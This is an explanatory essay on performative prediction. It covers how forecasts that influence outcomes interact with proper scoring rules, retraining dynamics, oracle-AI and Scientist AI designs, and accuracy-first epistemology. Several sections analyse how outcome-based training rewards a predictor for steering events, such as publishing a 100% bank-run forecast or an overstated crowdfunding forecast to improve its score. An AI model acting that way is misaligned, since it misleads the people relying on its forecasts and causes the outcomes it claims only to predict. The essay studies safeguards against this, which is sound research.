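# Keeping a Predictor's Training Blind to the Effects of Its Own Predictions

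## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts change the event they are about because people act on them. Researchers call such forecasts performative. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain that the word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as an apology or a promise, does something in the world instead of describing it. In *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2025), Fybish and Susnjak give two cases from hospitals. A forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A forecast that a patient will return to hospital soon after discharge can prompt extra follow-up care, and the patient then stays at home.

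Developers train forecasting systems to be accurate, but a forecast can turn out accurate because it helped bring about the event it predicted. Training that rewards accuracy may therefore also reward influencing events, even if nobody intended it to.

### Predictors and their scores

A predictor is a system trained to give accurate probabilities for questions about the world. Usually it is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers run the network on questions whose answers they know and compute a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. They then work out which small change to each adjustable number would lower the loss (the gradient), make those changes, and repeat. They save versions of the network, called checkpoints, as they go and keep the one they judge best. The training signal is everything that determines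 which version they keep: losses, gradients, rewards, and the choice among checkpoints. A manager who compares the track records of two finished predictors and discards the worse one also supplies a training signal.

To train for accuracy, developers need a way to grade a probability against the outcome. A common choice is the Brier score, which uses squared error. If the forecast is p, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it doesn't. The score is the negative of the penalty.

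Suppose a forecaster scored by the Brier score believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting either 90% or 50% would raise it to 0.25. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every dishonest report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that today's large language models learn from the logarithmic score during pretraining.

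A little algebra shows why honesty wins under the Brier score. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, then

expected penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and an honest report makes it zero. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.21 for the rain, and close to zero for a near-certainty. The forecaster can't affect tomorrow's weather, so she can only reduce the first term.

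That argument requires q to stay fixed while p varies. John McCarthy made this condition explicit in a 1956 paper on scoring rules by assuming that neither the forecaster nor the person who commissions the forecast can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) write in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most later work assumes the same.

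### The influence map

Where the assumption fails, the true probability of an event depends on the published forecast. The influence map f describes this dependence. If the published forecast is p, the true probability is f(p). For an event that forecasts cannot affect, f is constant. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change in response to astronomers' predictions.

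The map describes what a forecast causes, and causal notation helps distinguish this from correlation. The symbol do(·) marks a variable that someone sets from outside rather than observes. Heavy rain causes both flood warnings and floods, so P(flood | warning) is high even if warnings change nothing. By contrast, P(flood | do(warning)) is the chance of a flood when someone issues a warning whatever the weather. In this notation, f(p) = P(event | do(forecast = p)).

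A forecast p is a fixed point of the map if f(p) = p, which means it is still correct after it is published. Boeken and colleagues define a correct forecast this way. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it correct, and self-defeating if publishing it makes it incorrect.

A bank run is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that at least some of the people involved must misread what happened, as when the depositors conclude that the bank was insolvent all along. Merton had noticed that forecasters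 make the same mistake and cite the collapse as proof that they were right. A record of accurate forecasts therefore looks the same whether the forecaster foresaw events or caused them, so it can mislead both people and a training procedure that uses only that record.

Oesterheld and colleagues turned the bank run into numbers. In their version a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes

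f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The formula gives these values:

| Published forecast | True probability of a run after publication |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

The map has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, so a newspaper that prints any one of them gives its readers an accurate probability of a run. Its choice helps decide the bank's fate. The bank is fairly safe if the newspaper prints 10%, but will almost certainly fail if the newspaper prints 90%. Nothing in the bank's books before publication determines which number the newspaper should print.

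Other questions have no correct answer. Merton mentioned in a footnote the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. Boeken and colleagues give a deliberately crude example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the published probability of a large wave of infections is above 50%, and do nothing otherwise. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without distancing the wave always comes. So f(p) = 0 for every forecast above 50%, and f(p) = 1 for every forecast of 50% or less. No forecast equals the probability it produces, which means f has no fixed point. Even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the virus and the officials could not publish a correct probability.

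### When a correct public forecast exists

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that the forecaster's problem in the epidemic case extends to all of economics, because any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount his argument and the reply to it, which came a quarter of a century later.

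In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the likely winner (a bandwagon effect) or the likely loser (an underdog effect). Both works distinguish private predictions, which nobody acts on, from public ones. They show that a correct public prediction exists if the predicted quantity is bounded and the influence map from forecast to outcome is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

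The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, but school calculus is enough for a single probability. The gap f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because probabilities lie between zero and one. If f is continuous, the gap must therefore be zero at some p from 0 to 1, where f(p) = p.

The theorem does not apply to the epidemic map because the map jumps at 50%. If the officials had tightened restrictions gradually, so that f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 50% would have been correct, though every other forecast would still have defeated itself. So a strong self-defeating tendency rules out a correct forecast only if the reaction is also sudden.

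Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the whole influence map, including how far the public will believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone ever finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a richer model of general exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

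More recent work makes such forecasts easier to find, but only by a weaker standard. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who can randomise can efficiently learn, from observed outcomes alone, to pass a chosen set of calibration tests. (Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.) The result doesn't require continuity, so it covers maps with jumps. In the epidemic case, a forecaster could toss a coin between publishing 50% and publishing 51%. A wave follows every forecast of 50% and no forecast of 51%, so over many occasions waves come half the time and the average forecast is off by half a percentage point. But each individual forecast is badly wrong, so the accuracy of the average is little help to an official who has to act on one of them.

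For the bank, the 1954 theorem guarantees that at least one forecast would come true if printed. It does not determine which of the three such forecasts a forecaster will print. For a trained predictor, that depends in large part on the training signal.

### An AI that only answers questions

The issue has become pressing in AI safety because of a proposal for making very capable systems less dangerous. *Thinking inside the box*, an early paper on the idea, defines an "Oracle AI" as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. People decide what to do with the answers.

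The best-known current descendant is the Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a question-answering system that builds theories to explain the data it has seen and whose only "actions" are computing probabilities. The hope is that such a system could forecast the harm a plan would do, or serve as a check on other AI systems, without pursuing goals of its own.

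A system confined to giving answers can still affect the world through them, as the newspaper's AI shows. Suppose its developers score each published forecast against what then happens to the bank, and they have two versions to choose between. Both versions know the influence map perfectly and publish only fixed points, but one publishes 60% and the other 90%. Both are honest, so the term (p − q)² is zero for each, and the expected penalty comes only from the unpredictability of the event. That penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first version and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. Over enough occasions, the developers will keep the version that publishes 90%, and banks will fail nine times in ten instead of six, even though nobody asked for this and the version they keep need not want anything. A version that publishes 10% would also have an expected penalty of 0.09, so the scoring method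 rewards predictable outcomes, whether the bank is likely to fail or survive.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to get a good score: learning, which fits the forecast to the world as it is, and steering, which changes the world so that forecasts fit it better. Training on outcomes that follow publication rewards both. It pushes the predictor toward the performative optimum, the forecast with the best expected score when its effect on the outcome counts. That forecast need not be a fixed point. By contrast, a performatively stable forecast only has to score best against the outcomes it induced, with those outcomes held fixed.

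An oracle's safety depends on what its training rewards as well as on what it can do. Much of the earlier work on oracles was about how to contain a superintelligence that already existed. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, aim instead for a training process that is unlikely to give the system preferences about the world. Their central requirement, which they call consequence-invariance, is that training must not select among candidate predictors by the consequences of deploying their predictions. Another approach is the counterfactual oracle, which learns only from occasions when nobody saw its answer.

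A predictor whose training is blind to the effects of its predictions can still forecast those effects. The newspaper's AI has to predict how readers will react, or it could find a fixed point only by luck. *AI Safety* (2026) applies this distinction to the Scientist AI, which can forecast how an action might change the world but does no better on its training objective by causing that change. Whether anyone can build such a system depends on whether developers can arrange training so that no output is ever rewarded for the outcome it causes.

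## What a scoring rule rewards when the forecast moves the outcome

The two versions of the newspaper's AI that published 60% and 90% were both honest, but one got a better Brier score. If a predictor may publish any number, the score can also favour a wrong forecast.

The expected penalty has the same form as it had for the weather, except that the true probability q now depends on the published forecast p:

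expected penalty = (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q = f(p).

Publishing a fixed point still makes the squared error (p − q)² zero, but a forecaster can now also shrink the variance q(1 − q) by pushing q towards 0 or 1. A misleading forecast scores better than an honest one whenever it cuts the variance by more than it adds to the squared error. (Some scoring rules for conditional forecasts delete the variance term for this reason.)

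Suppose a website publishes the probability that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. Donors prefer to back likely winners, so each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.4 of a point to the campaign's real chance:

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6).

The only fixed point is 60%. The penalties work out as follows.

| Published forecast | True probability | Squared error | Variance | Expected penalty |
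|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.0036 | 0.2464 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.0324 | 0.2016 | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.240 |

The best-scoring report is 80%, after which the campaign has a 68% chance. Even a report of 100%, which is 24 points too high, scores as well on average as the honest report of 60%. Moving from 60% to 80% improves the average score by only 0.008 per forecast, but training over many forecasts can pick up a small, consistent gain.

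### The influence term

Calculus shows where the pull away from 60% comes from. The expected score is the negative of the expected penalty, and its derivative with respect to the published forecast is

2(q − p) + (2p − 1) f′(p).

The matching term, 2(q − p), rewards moving the forecast towards the true probability, while the influence term, (2p − 1) f′(p), rewards moving the true probability itself. The slope of the influence map, f′(p), is how much the true probability changes per unit change in the forecast, and 2p − 1 is how much better the forecaster scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. For example, a website that has published a forecast of 60% receives a penalty of 0.16 if the campaign succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, so it scores 0.2 better if the campaign succeeds.

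At a forecast of 60%, the matching term is zero and the influence term is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so raising the forecast above the truth improves the score. At 80%, the matching term is −0.24 and the influence term is +0.24, so they cancel and the score peaks.

The influence term includes the changes in both the variance and the squared error when q moves.

The direction of the distortion depends on how people react. If readers work to prevent the forecast event, the slope is negative. For an event that is more likely than not, the score then rewards understating the danger, because reassured readers do less to stop it. With f(p) = 0.6 − 0.4(p − 0.6), the best-scoring report is about 58%, and with that report the true probability is about 61%. The distortion is smaller than in the crowdfunding case, but an understated warning is arguably the worse kind of error.

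Oesterheld and colleagues derive the same split for every differentiable strictly proper scoring rule. If G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is p, the matching term is G″(p)(q − p) and the influence term is G′(p) f′(p). For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which gives the formula above.

They also show that a stop-gradient on q, an instruction in training code to treat q as a constant, deletes the influence term. The slope f′(p) then never enters the calculation, leaving only the matching term, which is zero only at a fixed point.

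Ordinary supervised training ignores a forecast's influence on the outcome by default. A developer records what happened, and the training code computes how each forecast should have differed given that outcome. The calculation treats the outcome as fixed, even though a different forecast might have led to a different one. Kehrenberg and colleagues write out the full gradient, which has an extra term for how the distribution of outcomes shifts as the model's parameters change. The methods they describe for computing this term need a mathematical model of how the world responds. Training on recorded outcomes therefore leaves the term out unless a developer adds it. Developers can still reward influence in another way, for instance by comparing several retrained models and keeping the one with the best record.

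### Performative optimum and performative stability

The standard definitions come from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), whose *Performative Prediction* brought the subject into machine learning. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, two of its four authors, later reused the title.) Write θ for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after people start using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

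PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. A performatively stable model θ\* has the lowest average loss when every model is evaluated on the same data, drawn from D(θ\*). If developers retrain a stable model on the data it produced, they get the same model back.

Oesterheld and colleagues note that for single forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. In the crowdfunding case, the optimal forecast is 80% and the stable forecast is 60%.

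Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In the simplest version, a forecaster says that the chance of heads is ½ + θ, and the real chance then becomes ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal choice is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The crowdfunding campaign follows the same formula, with μ = 0.06 and ε = 0.4.

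Under these formulas, the gap between the honest forecast and the best-scoring one grows quickly as the influence increases. At an influence of 0.1, the honest forecast is 56.7% and the best-scoring one is 57.5%, a difference that hardly matters. At 0.4 they are 60% and 80%. At 0.45 the honest forecast is about 61%, and the best-scoring one has reached the maximum of 100%.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related distinction from game theory. An optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a move after working out how the follower will respond. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the other's move as given. Training with a stop-gradient puts the predictor in the position of a player in a Nash equilibrium, because each update treats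 the outcome as given.

### How far the best report is from the truth

At a fixed point the matching term is zero, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 100% can be optimal only if the influence term is zero there too. Under the Brier score, that requires either a forecast of exactly 50% or a map that is flat at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if smooth influence maps are drawn at random, by a process that doesn't single out particular values or slopes, then with probability one no fixed point strictly between 0 and 100% is the best-scoring report. Changing the scoring rule doesn't avoid the problem altogether, because for any strictly proper rule and any such fixed point, they construct a map with that single fixed point, and a slope below 1, on which some other report scores better.

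So dishonest reports are the normal case, but they need not be badly dishonest. For the Brier score, setting the derivative to zero gives

p − q = (p − ½) f′(p).

The gap between report and truth is the slope of the map times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the crowdfunding case that is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 points. A forecast can't be more than 50 points from 50%, so with a slope of 0.05 the gap can't exceed 2.5 points. The paper proves a general bound of this kind, and in its simulations with two outcomes the gap reaches the bound for slopes up to 0.5.

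The gap also depends on the score. It is at most half the slope under the Brier score and about 0.22 times the slope under the logarithmic score. On the crowdfunding map, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 73%, which makes the campaign's real chance about 65%. That report is about 8 points too high, but it is closer to the truth than 80%, the best report under the Brier score.

The bank reacts more strongly to forecasts, and the best report there under the Brier score is 100%, which is not one of the three fixed points. If the predictor forecasts a bank run with 100% probability, the chance of a run is 94.6% and the expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%. The logarithmic score would at least rule out the 100% report, because it gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast as certain doesn't happen. Oesterheld and colleagues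 observe that the best reports under the quadratic score, which is equivalent to Brier, are often at or near 0 or 100% even when the true probability is not.

They also ran a simulation with five possible outcomes. A forecast was a list of five probabilities, and the influence map was a randomly drawn matrix that turned the published list into the true one. They generated 1,000 maps and dropped 52 that took longer than two minutes to solve, leaving 948. The mean inaccuracy of the best report, measured as the straight-line distance between the published list and the true one, was 0.100. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives about that distance. The middle half of the runs had inaccuracies between 0.042 and 0.138. The error correlated modestly with the strength of the influence (0.31) and somewhat more with how lopsided the honest forecast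 was (0.41).

Nobody knows how closely random matrices resemble real readers, so 0.100 isn't an estimate for any actual forecaster. But it does suggest that large errors don't depend on contrived maps.

### Trying to repair the scoring rule

With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as anyone wants. In terms of G, the gap at the best report is

p − q = f′(p) G′(p)/G″(p),

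so the designer needs a rule for which G′ is small compared with G″ everywhere. An exponential has this property. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), then G″(p) = K e^(Kp), and the gap is just f′(p)/K. For the crowdfunding map, K = 40 keeps the best report within one percentage point of the truth. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such a rule exists for any required accuracy, as long as the designer knows an upper limit on the slope of the map.

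The rule penalizes the same small misreport very differently depending on the true probability. The misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score by an amount proportional to G″(p). With K = 40, this penalty is nearly 800 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A predictor trained on this score could become very precise about likely events while learning almost nothing about the rest. The paper compares this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. Every proper rule that guarantees a small error has the same defect, and the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties for the same misreport grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

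Even then, the repaired rule only brings reports close to some fixed point, and it still scores some fixed points higher than others. G is convex for every proper scoring rule, so a fixed point between two others never scores best. With the exponential above, G rises steeply with p, so the 90% fixed point scores best of the bank's three.

No such repair exists for three or more outcomes. If the designer knows only a limit on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes, some error remains possible under every proper scoring rule, and when the influence is weak, that error is at least proportional to it. Informally, forecasts for two outcomes lie along a line, so it's enough for the stakes to rise steeply along that line. Forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle, where steep stakes in one direction don't penalise a sideways misreport much, and that misreport may still influence the outcome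 in a way that raises the predictor's score.

Most questions worth asking a powerful predictor have more than two possible answers, so this result rules out the most direct fix. Breaking a question into yes-or-no parts may not solve the problem, because publishing one answer may influence the others, and the two-outcome theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Retraining with the outcome held fixed

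The alternative is to keep the scoring rule and change how training uses it. Developers publish a forecast, observe how often the event happens, fit the next forecast to that frequency as if the published forecast had not affected it, and repeat. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. With a strictly proper scoring rule and plenty of data, each new forecast is the true probability of the event under the previous forecast.

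If the crowdfunding website starts with a forecast of 80%, the report with the best score, the campaigns succeed 68% of the time, so the next forecast is 68%. The forecasts after that are 63.2%, 61.3% and 60.5%, and they settle at 60%. If the website starts at 20%, the next forecasts are 44%, 53.6% and 57.4%, and they also settle at 60%. Each forecast is four tenths as far from 60% as the one before it.

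The expected penalty rises from 0.232 to 0.240 as the forecast falls from 80%. Retraining continues even though it worsens the predictor's score, because each step compares forecasts only with outcomes that have already happened. A procedure that rewarded the predictor for influencing outcomes would have kept the forecast at 80%.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the condition under which this works for models in general. Let L measure how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount. Let γ measure how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the gradient of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. If

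ρ = Lβ/γ < 1,

then there is exactly one stable model, and every round of retraining shrinks the distance to it by at least the factor ρ. They prove a similar result, with a stricter limit on L, for taking one gradient step per round in place of a full refit. For a single probability under the Brier score, β and γ are equal, and the condition says that the influence map must have a slope of less than 1 everywhere. The crowdfunding map passes, with ρ = 0.4.

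If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In the epidemic example, a forecast of 100% prevents the wave, so the next forecast is 0%. That forecast lets the wave happen, so the one after it is 100%, and the cycle repeats. Maps from forecast to outcome often have jumps like this one. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a fixed threshold.

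Much of what researchers have learned since 2020 about the case ρ > 1 is discouraging. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody expects a fast method. This holds even with a squared loss and a linear response to the model. The hardness comes from having many parameters. For one yes-or-no question with a continuous influence map, a forecaster could approximate a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval.

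Farina and Perdomo get around the obstacle by allowing randomisation. Developers publish from a mixture of models and require only that no single model would have done better on the pooled data. Such a mixture exists however people respond to predictions, even if their response is discontinuous, and if ρ is at most 1, the average of its models is itself a stable model. Their method finds a mixture in a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This greatly reduces the deployments needed for a small statistical model, but doesn't help with a neural network that has billions of parameters. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

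Performative optima are harder to reach than stable points. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain part of the reason. Developers can check that a model is stable by retraining it once on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. To check that it is optimal, they would have to compare it with every other model, each on the data that model would have produced. The survey describes two broad approaches, which are to deploy many models and track their scores, or to fit a model of the world's response and optimise through that. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) takes the first because the gradient of the performative risk is rarely available.

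This difficulty offers little reassurance, because the hard part is learning how the world responds to forecasts, and the newspaper's AI has to learn that anyway to forecast well.

### What the starting point decides

When ρ is below 1, the effect of the starting point fades with retraining. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a family of cases, including the crowdfunding map, in which the outcome is a multiple of the prediction plus a part that doesn't depend on the model. In these cases the effect shrinks geometrically, so two rounds are enough to calculate the fixed point. The website's forecast falls by 12 points and then by 4.8, and the ratio of the second fall to the first gives the influence, 0.4, needed for the calculation. Procedures that average over rounds need more care. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) leaves the early rounds out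 of the average because otherwise the initial predictor would affect the result too much.

Hardt also shows that penalising large predictions can make retraining converge when forecasts strongly influence outcomes. However, the penalty rewards forecasts that are lower than the real chance. On the crowdfunding map, adding 0.2p² to the Brier penalty would make the website's forecast settle at 45%, while the campaign's real chance would be 54%. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties because the penalised score would no longer reward honest forecasts, even of things forecasts don't affect, such as the weather.

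The bank-run map has three fixed points, so it can't meet any condition that guarantees a unique one. If the newspaper's AI starts by predicting a 50% chance of failure, retraining moves the prediction to 47.6%, 44.6%, 41.0% and eventually 10%. If it starts at 70%, the prediction moves to 71.8%, 73.8%, 75.9% and eventually 90%. The dividing line is 60%, so starting at 59% leads to a fairly safe bank and starting at 61% leads to one that is very likely to fail, although the first few steps in either direction are tiny.

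The slope of the map explains the pattern. Retraining converges to a fixed point if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and moves away from it if the slope is steeper. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, but about 1.2 at 60%. A forecast of exactly 60% would reproduce itself, but sampling noise in the data would soon move it away from 60%.

Retraining and the Brier score therefore both lead away from 60% on this map, but for different reasons. The score ranks 60% last because a run is hardest to predict there, whereas retraining moves away from it because small errors grow. Retraining does not always favor the more predictable outcome. On the crowdfunding map, where small errors shrink, it settled on the less predictable one.

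Blind updating removes the predictor's reward for preferring one fixed point to another, but it doesn't determine which one the predictor reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues say that depends on contingent facts such as how the model was initialised. They expect such a predictor to be safer than one that optimises its choice, because it reports what it believes rather than picking an outcome to serve a goal. That seems right, but depositors can lose their money with either kind of predictor. If a newspaper's AI first learned from quiet years, when runs were rare, its forecast would drift to 10%, whereas the same AI launched just after a banking panic could drift to 90%. Developers who understood the map from forecasts to outcomes could choose the starting point, and would then have to decide which self-fulfilling forecast they wanted.

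## Whether accuracy should count a belief's effects on the world

People can face the same choice as the newspaper's AI. Suppose someone knows that believing a claim would help make it true, or would make her other beliefs more accurate. Is that a reason to believe it?

Philosophers discuss this question within accuracy-first epistemology, which treats accuracy as the fundamental good for beliefs and tries to derive the rules of rational belief from it. They grade credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, with proper scoring rules, most often the Brier score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) describes the method as ordinary decision theory, except that a person chooses among credences instead of actions and values each outcome only for how well her credences represent the world. Early versions assumed, as McCarthy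 had for forecasts, that her choice of credence does not affect which state of the world is actual.

### Greaves's cases

In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asked what happens without that assumption. Three of her cases have become standard.

In the Promotion example, Alice's insecure boss favours candidates who lack confidence, and Alice is bad at pretending. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x.

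In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x.

In the Imps example, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. Each therefore has a 50% chance of coming out if she is certain the child is there, and all ten will come out if she persuades herself that no child is there.

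In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein (2017) work out the expected Brier penalty for each possible credence, taking into account that credence's effects on the world. In the Imps case, they assume that Emily's other ten credences match the chances.

| Case | Expected penalty at credence x | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | x³ + (1 − x)³ | 50% |
| Leap | x(1 − x) | 0% and 100% |
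| Imps (total for eleven beliefs) | 1 + 3x − 1.5x² | 0% |

Under the Imps formula, an honest Emily receives a penalty of 2.5. She is right about the child in front of her, which adds nothing, but her 50% credence about each of the ten others adds 0.25. If she denies that the child in front of her exists, she receives a penalty of 1 for that belief and none for the rest. Greaves calls this offer an epistemic bribe. The two penalties would be equal with four children in the summerhouse, and with five or more, denying the child would give the lower penalty.

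### Causal and evidential versions

Decision theorists disagree about how an action's effects should count. Causal decision theorists ask how likely each outcome would be if a person performed the action. Evidential decision theorists ask how likely each outcome is given the news that she performs it. For credences, the two versions of the expected penalty are

causal: sum over w of c(w ‖ adopting b) × I(b, w)

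evidential: sum over w of c(w | adopting b) × I(b, w)

Here c is the person's current credence function, b is the one she is considering, w is a possible state of the world, and I(b, w) is the inaccuracy of b in that state. The double bar means supposing that she brings b about, much like do(·), and the single bar means conditioning on her having b.

The two versions agree in Promotion, Leap and Imps, because the belief itself causes the change and the person knows the chances. They disagree when a belief is only a symptom. Suppose an illness has a mild form that makes patients optimistic and a severe form that makes them doubtful, but optimism itself doesn't affect recovery. A patient who thinks she has a 50% chance of recovering also knows that 99% of patients who are 99% confident recover, compared with half of those who are 50% confident. On the evidential version, a credence of 99% has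 an expected penalty of about 0.01 and a credence of 50% has one of 0.25, so she should raise her confidence to 99%, which looks like wishful thinking. On the causal version, the expected penalty for 99% is about 0.49, so she should stay at 50%.

Both versions give odd results in Leap. They rule out a credence of 60% in success, even though Bob's chance of success would then be exactly 60%, and they rank certainty of falling as highly as certainty of success. In Imps, they require Emily to deny what she can plainly see.

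Counting a belief's effects gives an answer that looks right in Promotion, a credence of 50%, but only because the influence term happens to be zero there. If Alice's chance of promotion were 0.8(1 − x), where x is her credence that she will be promoted, only a credence of about 44% would match her chance. Counting effects would instead favour a credence of about 46%, at which her chance would be about 43%.

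### Whether Emily's bribe really pays

Accuracy-first philosophers could accept Greaves's way of counting effects and still dispute how she totals accuracy in Imps. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, object that she scores only eleven of Emily's beliefs. Anyone with those beliefs is also committed to credences in every combination of them, such as the claim that there is a child on the grass if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If Emily takes the bribe, her credence in that claim falls from 50% to 0, while its chance of being true rises from 50% to 100%.

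The eleven claims can be true or false in 2,048 combinations. An honest Emily spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 in which the visible child exists, while a bribed Emily is certain of a single combination, which is false. Averaged over every proposition that can be built from the eleven claims, the bribed Emily's Brier penalty is 0.5, the worst possible for anyone who obeys the laws of probability, and the honest Emily's is about 0.25.

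This defeats the bribe in Imps, but Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that other bribes survive. Suppose two events have chances of 90% and 50%, and a forecaster's credences match them. If she raises the first credence to 91%, the second event becomes certain, and she can raise her credence in it to 100%. Her expected penalty on those two beliefs then falls from 0.34 to about 0.09. Their reply also depends on scoring every belief, whereas a developer normally scores a predictor only on questions the developer has chosen. If Emily were scored only on her eleven questions, taking the bribe would still lower her expected penalty.

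A blanket ban on making one belief less accurate to improve others would rule out every bribe. The philosopher Selim Berker defends something close to this, but Joyce and Weatherson think it forbids too much. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 40% that it will rain next week and 40% that it won't. Moving both to 50% reduces her average penalty for inaccuracy from 0.26 to 0.25 whether or not it rains, even though one of the two credences must become less accurate. Joyce and Weatherson regard this as a sound correction. The distinction that matters to them is between credences that constitute an accurate picture of the world and credences that cause such a picture to become accurate. Correcting the rain credences improves the picture without affecting the weather.

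### Belief should fit the world

Konek and Levinstein base a fuller reply on a similar distinction. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Actions are good when they make the world match what someone wants, whereas beliefs are good when they match the world.

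They conclude that Greaves's calculation evaluates an action, the act of adopting a belief, when it should evaluate the state of having it. For a state, the expected penalty is normally

sum over w of c(w) × I(b, w).

The probabilities no longer depend on b. A person compares alternative credences against the world as it is, including any effects her actual credences have on it. She is irrational if she should judge some alternative more accurate than her own.

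By this test, Emily must believe that the child is there. Bob may have any credence at all, because each one matches his chance of success. Alice must have a credence of 50%. If her credence is 30%, she knows that her chance is 70%, so she should judge a credence of 70% more accurate than hers. But if she moved to 70%, her chance would fall to 30%.

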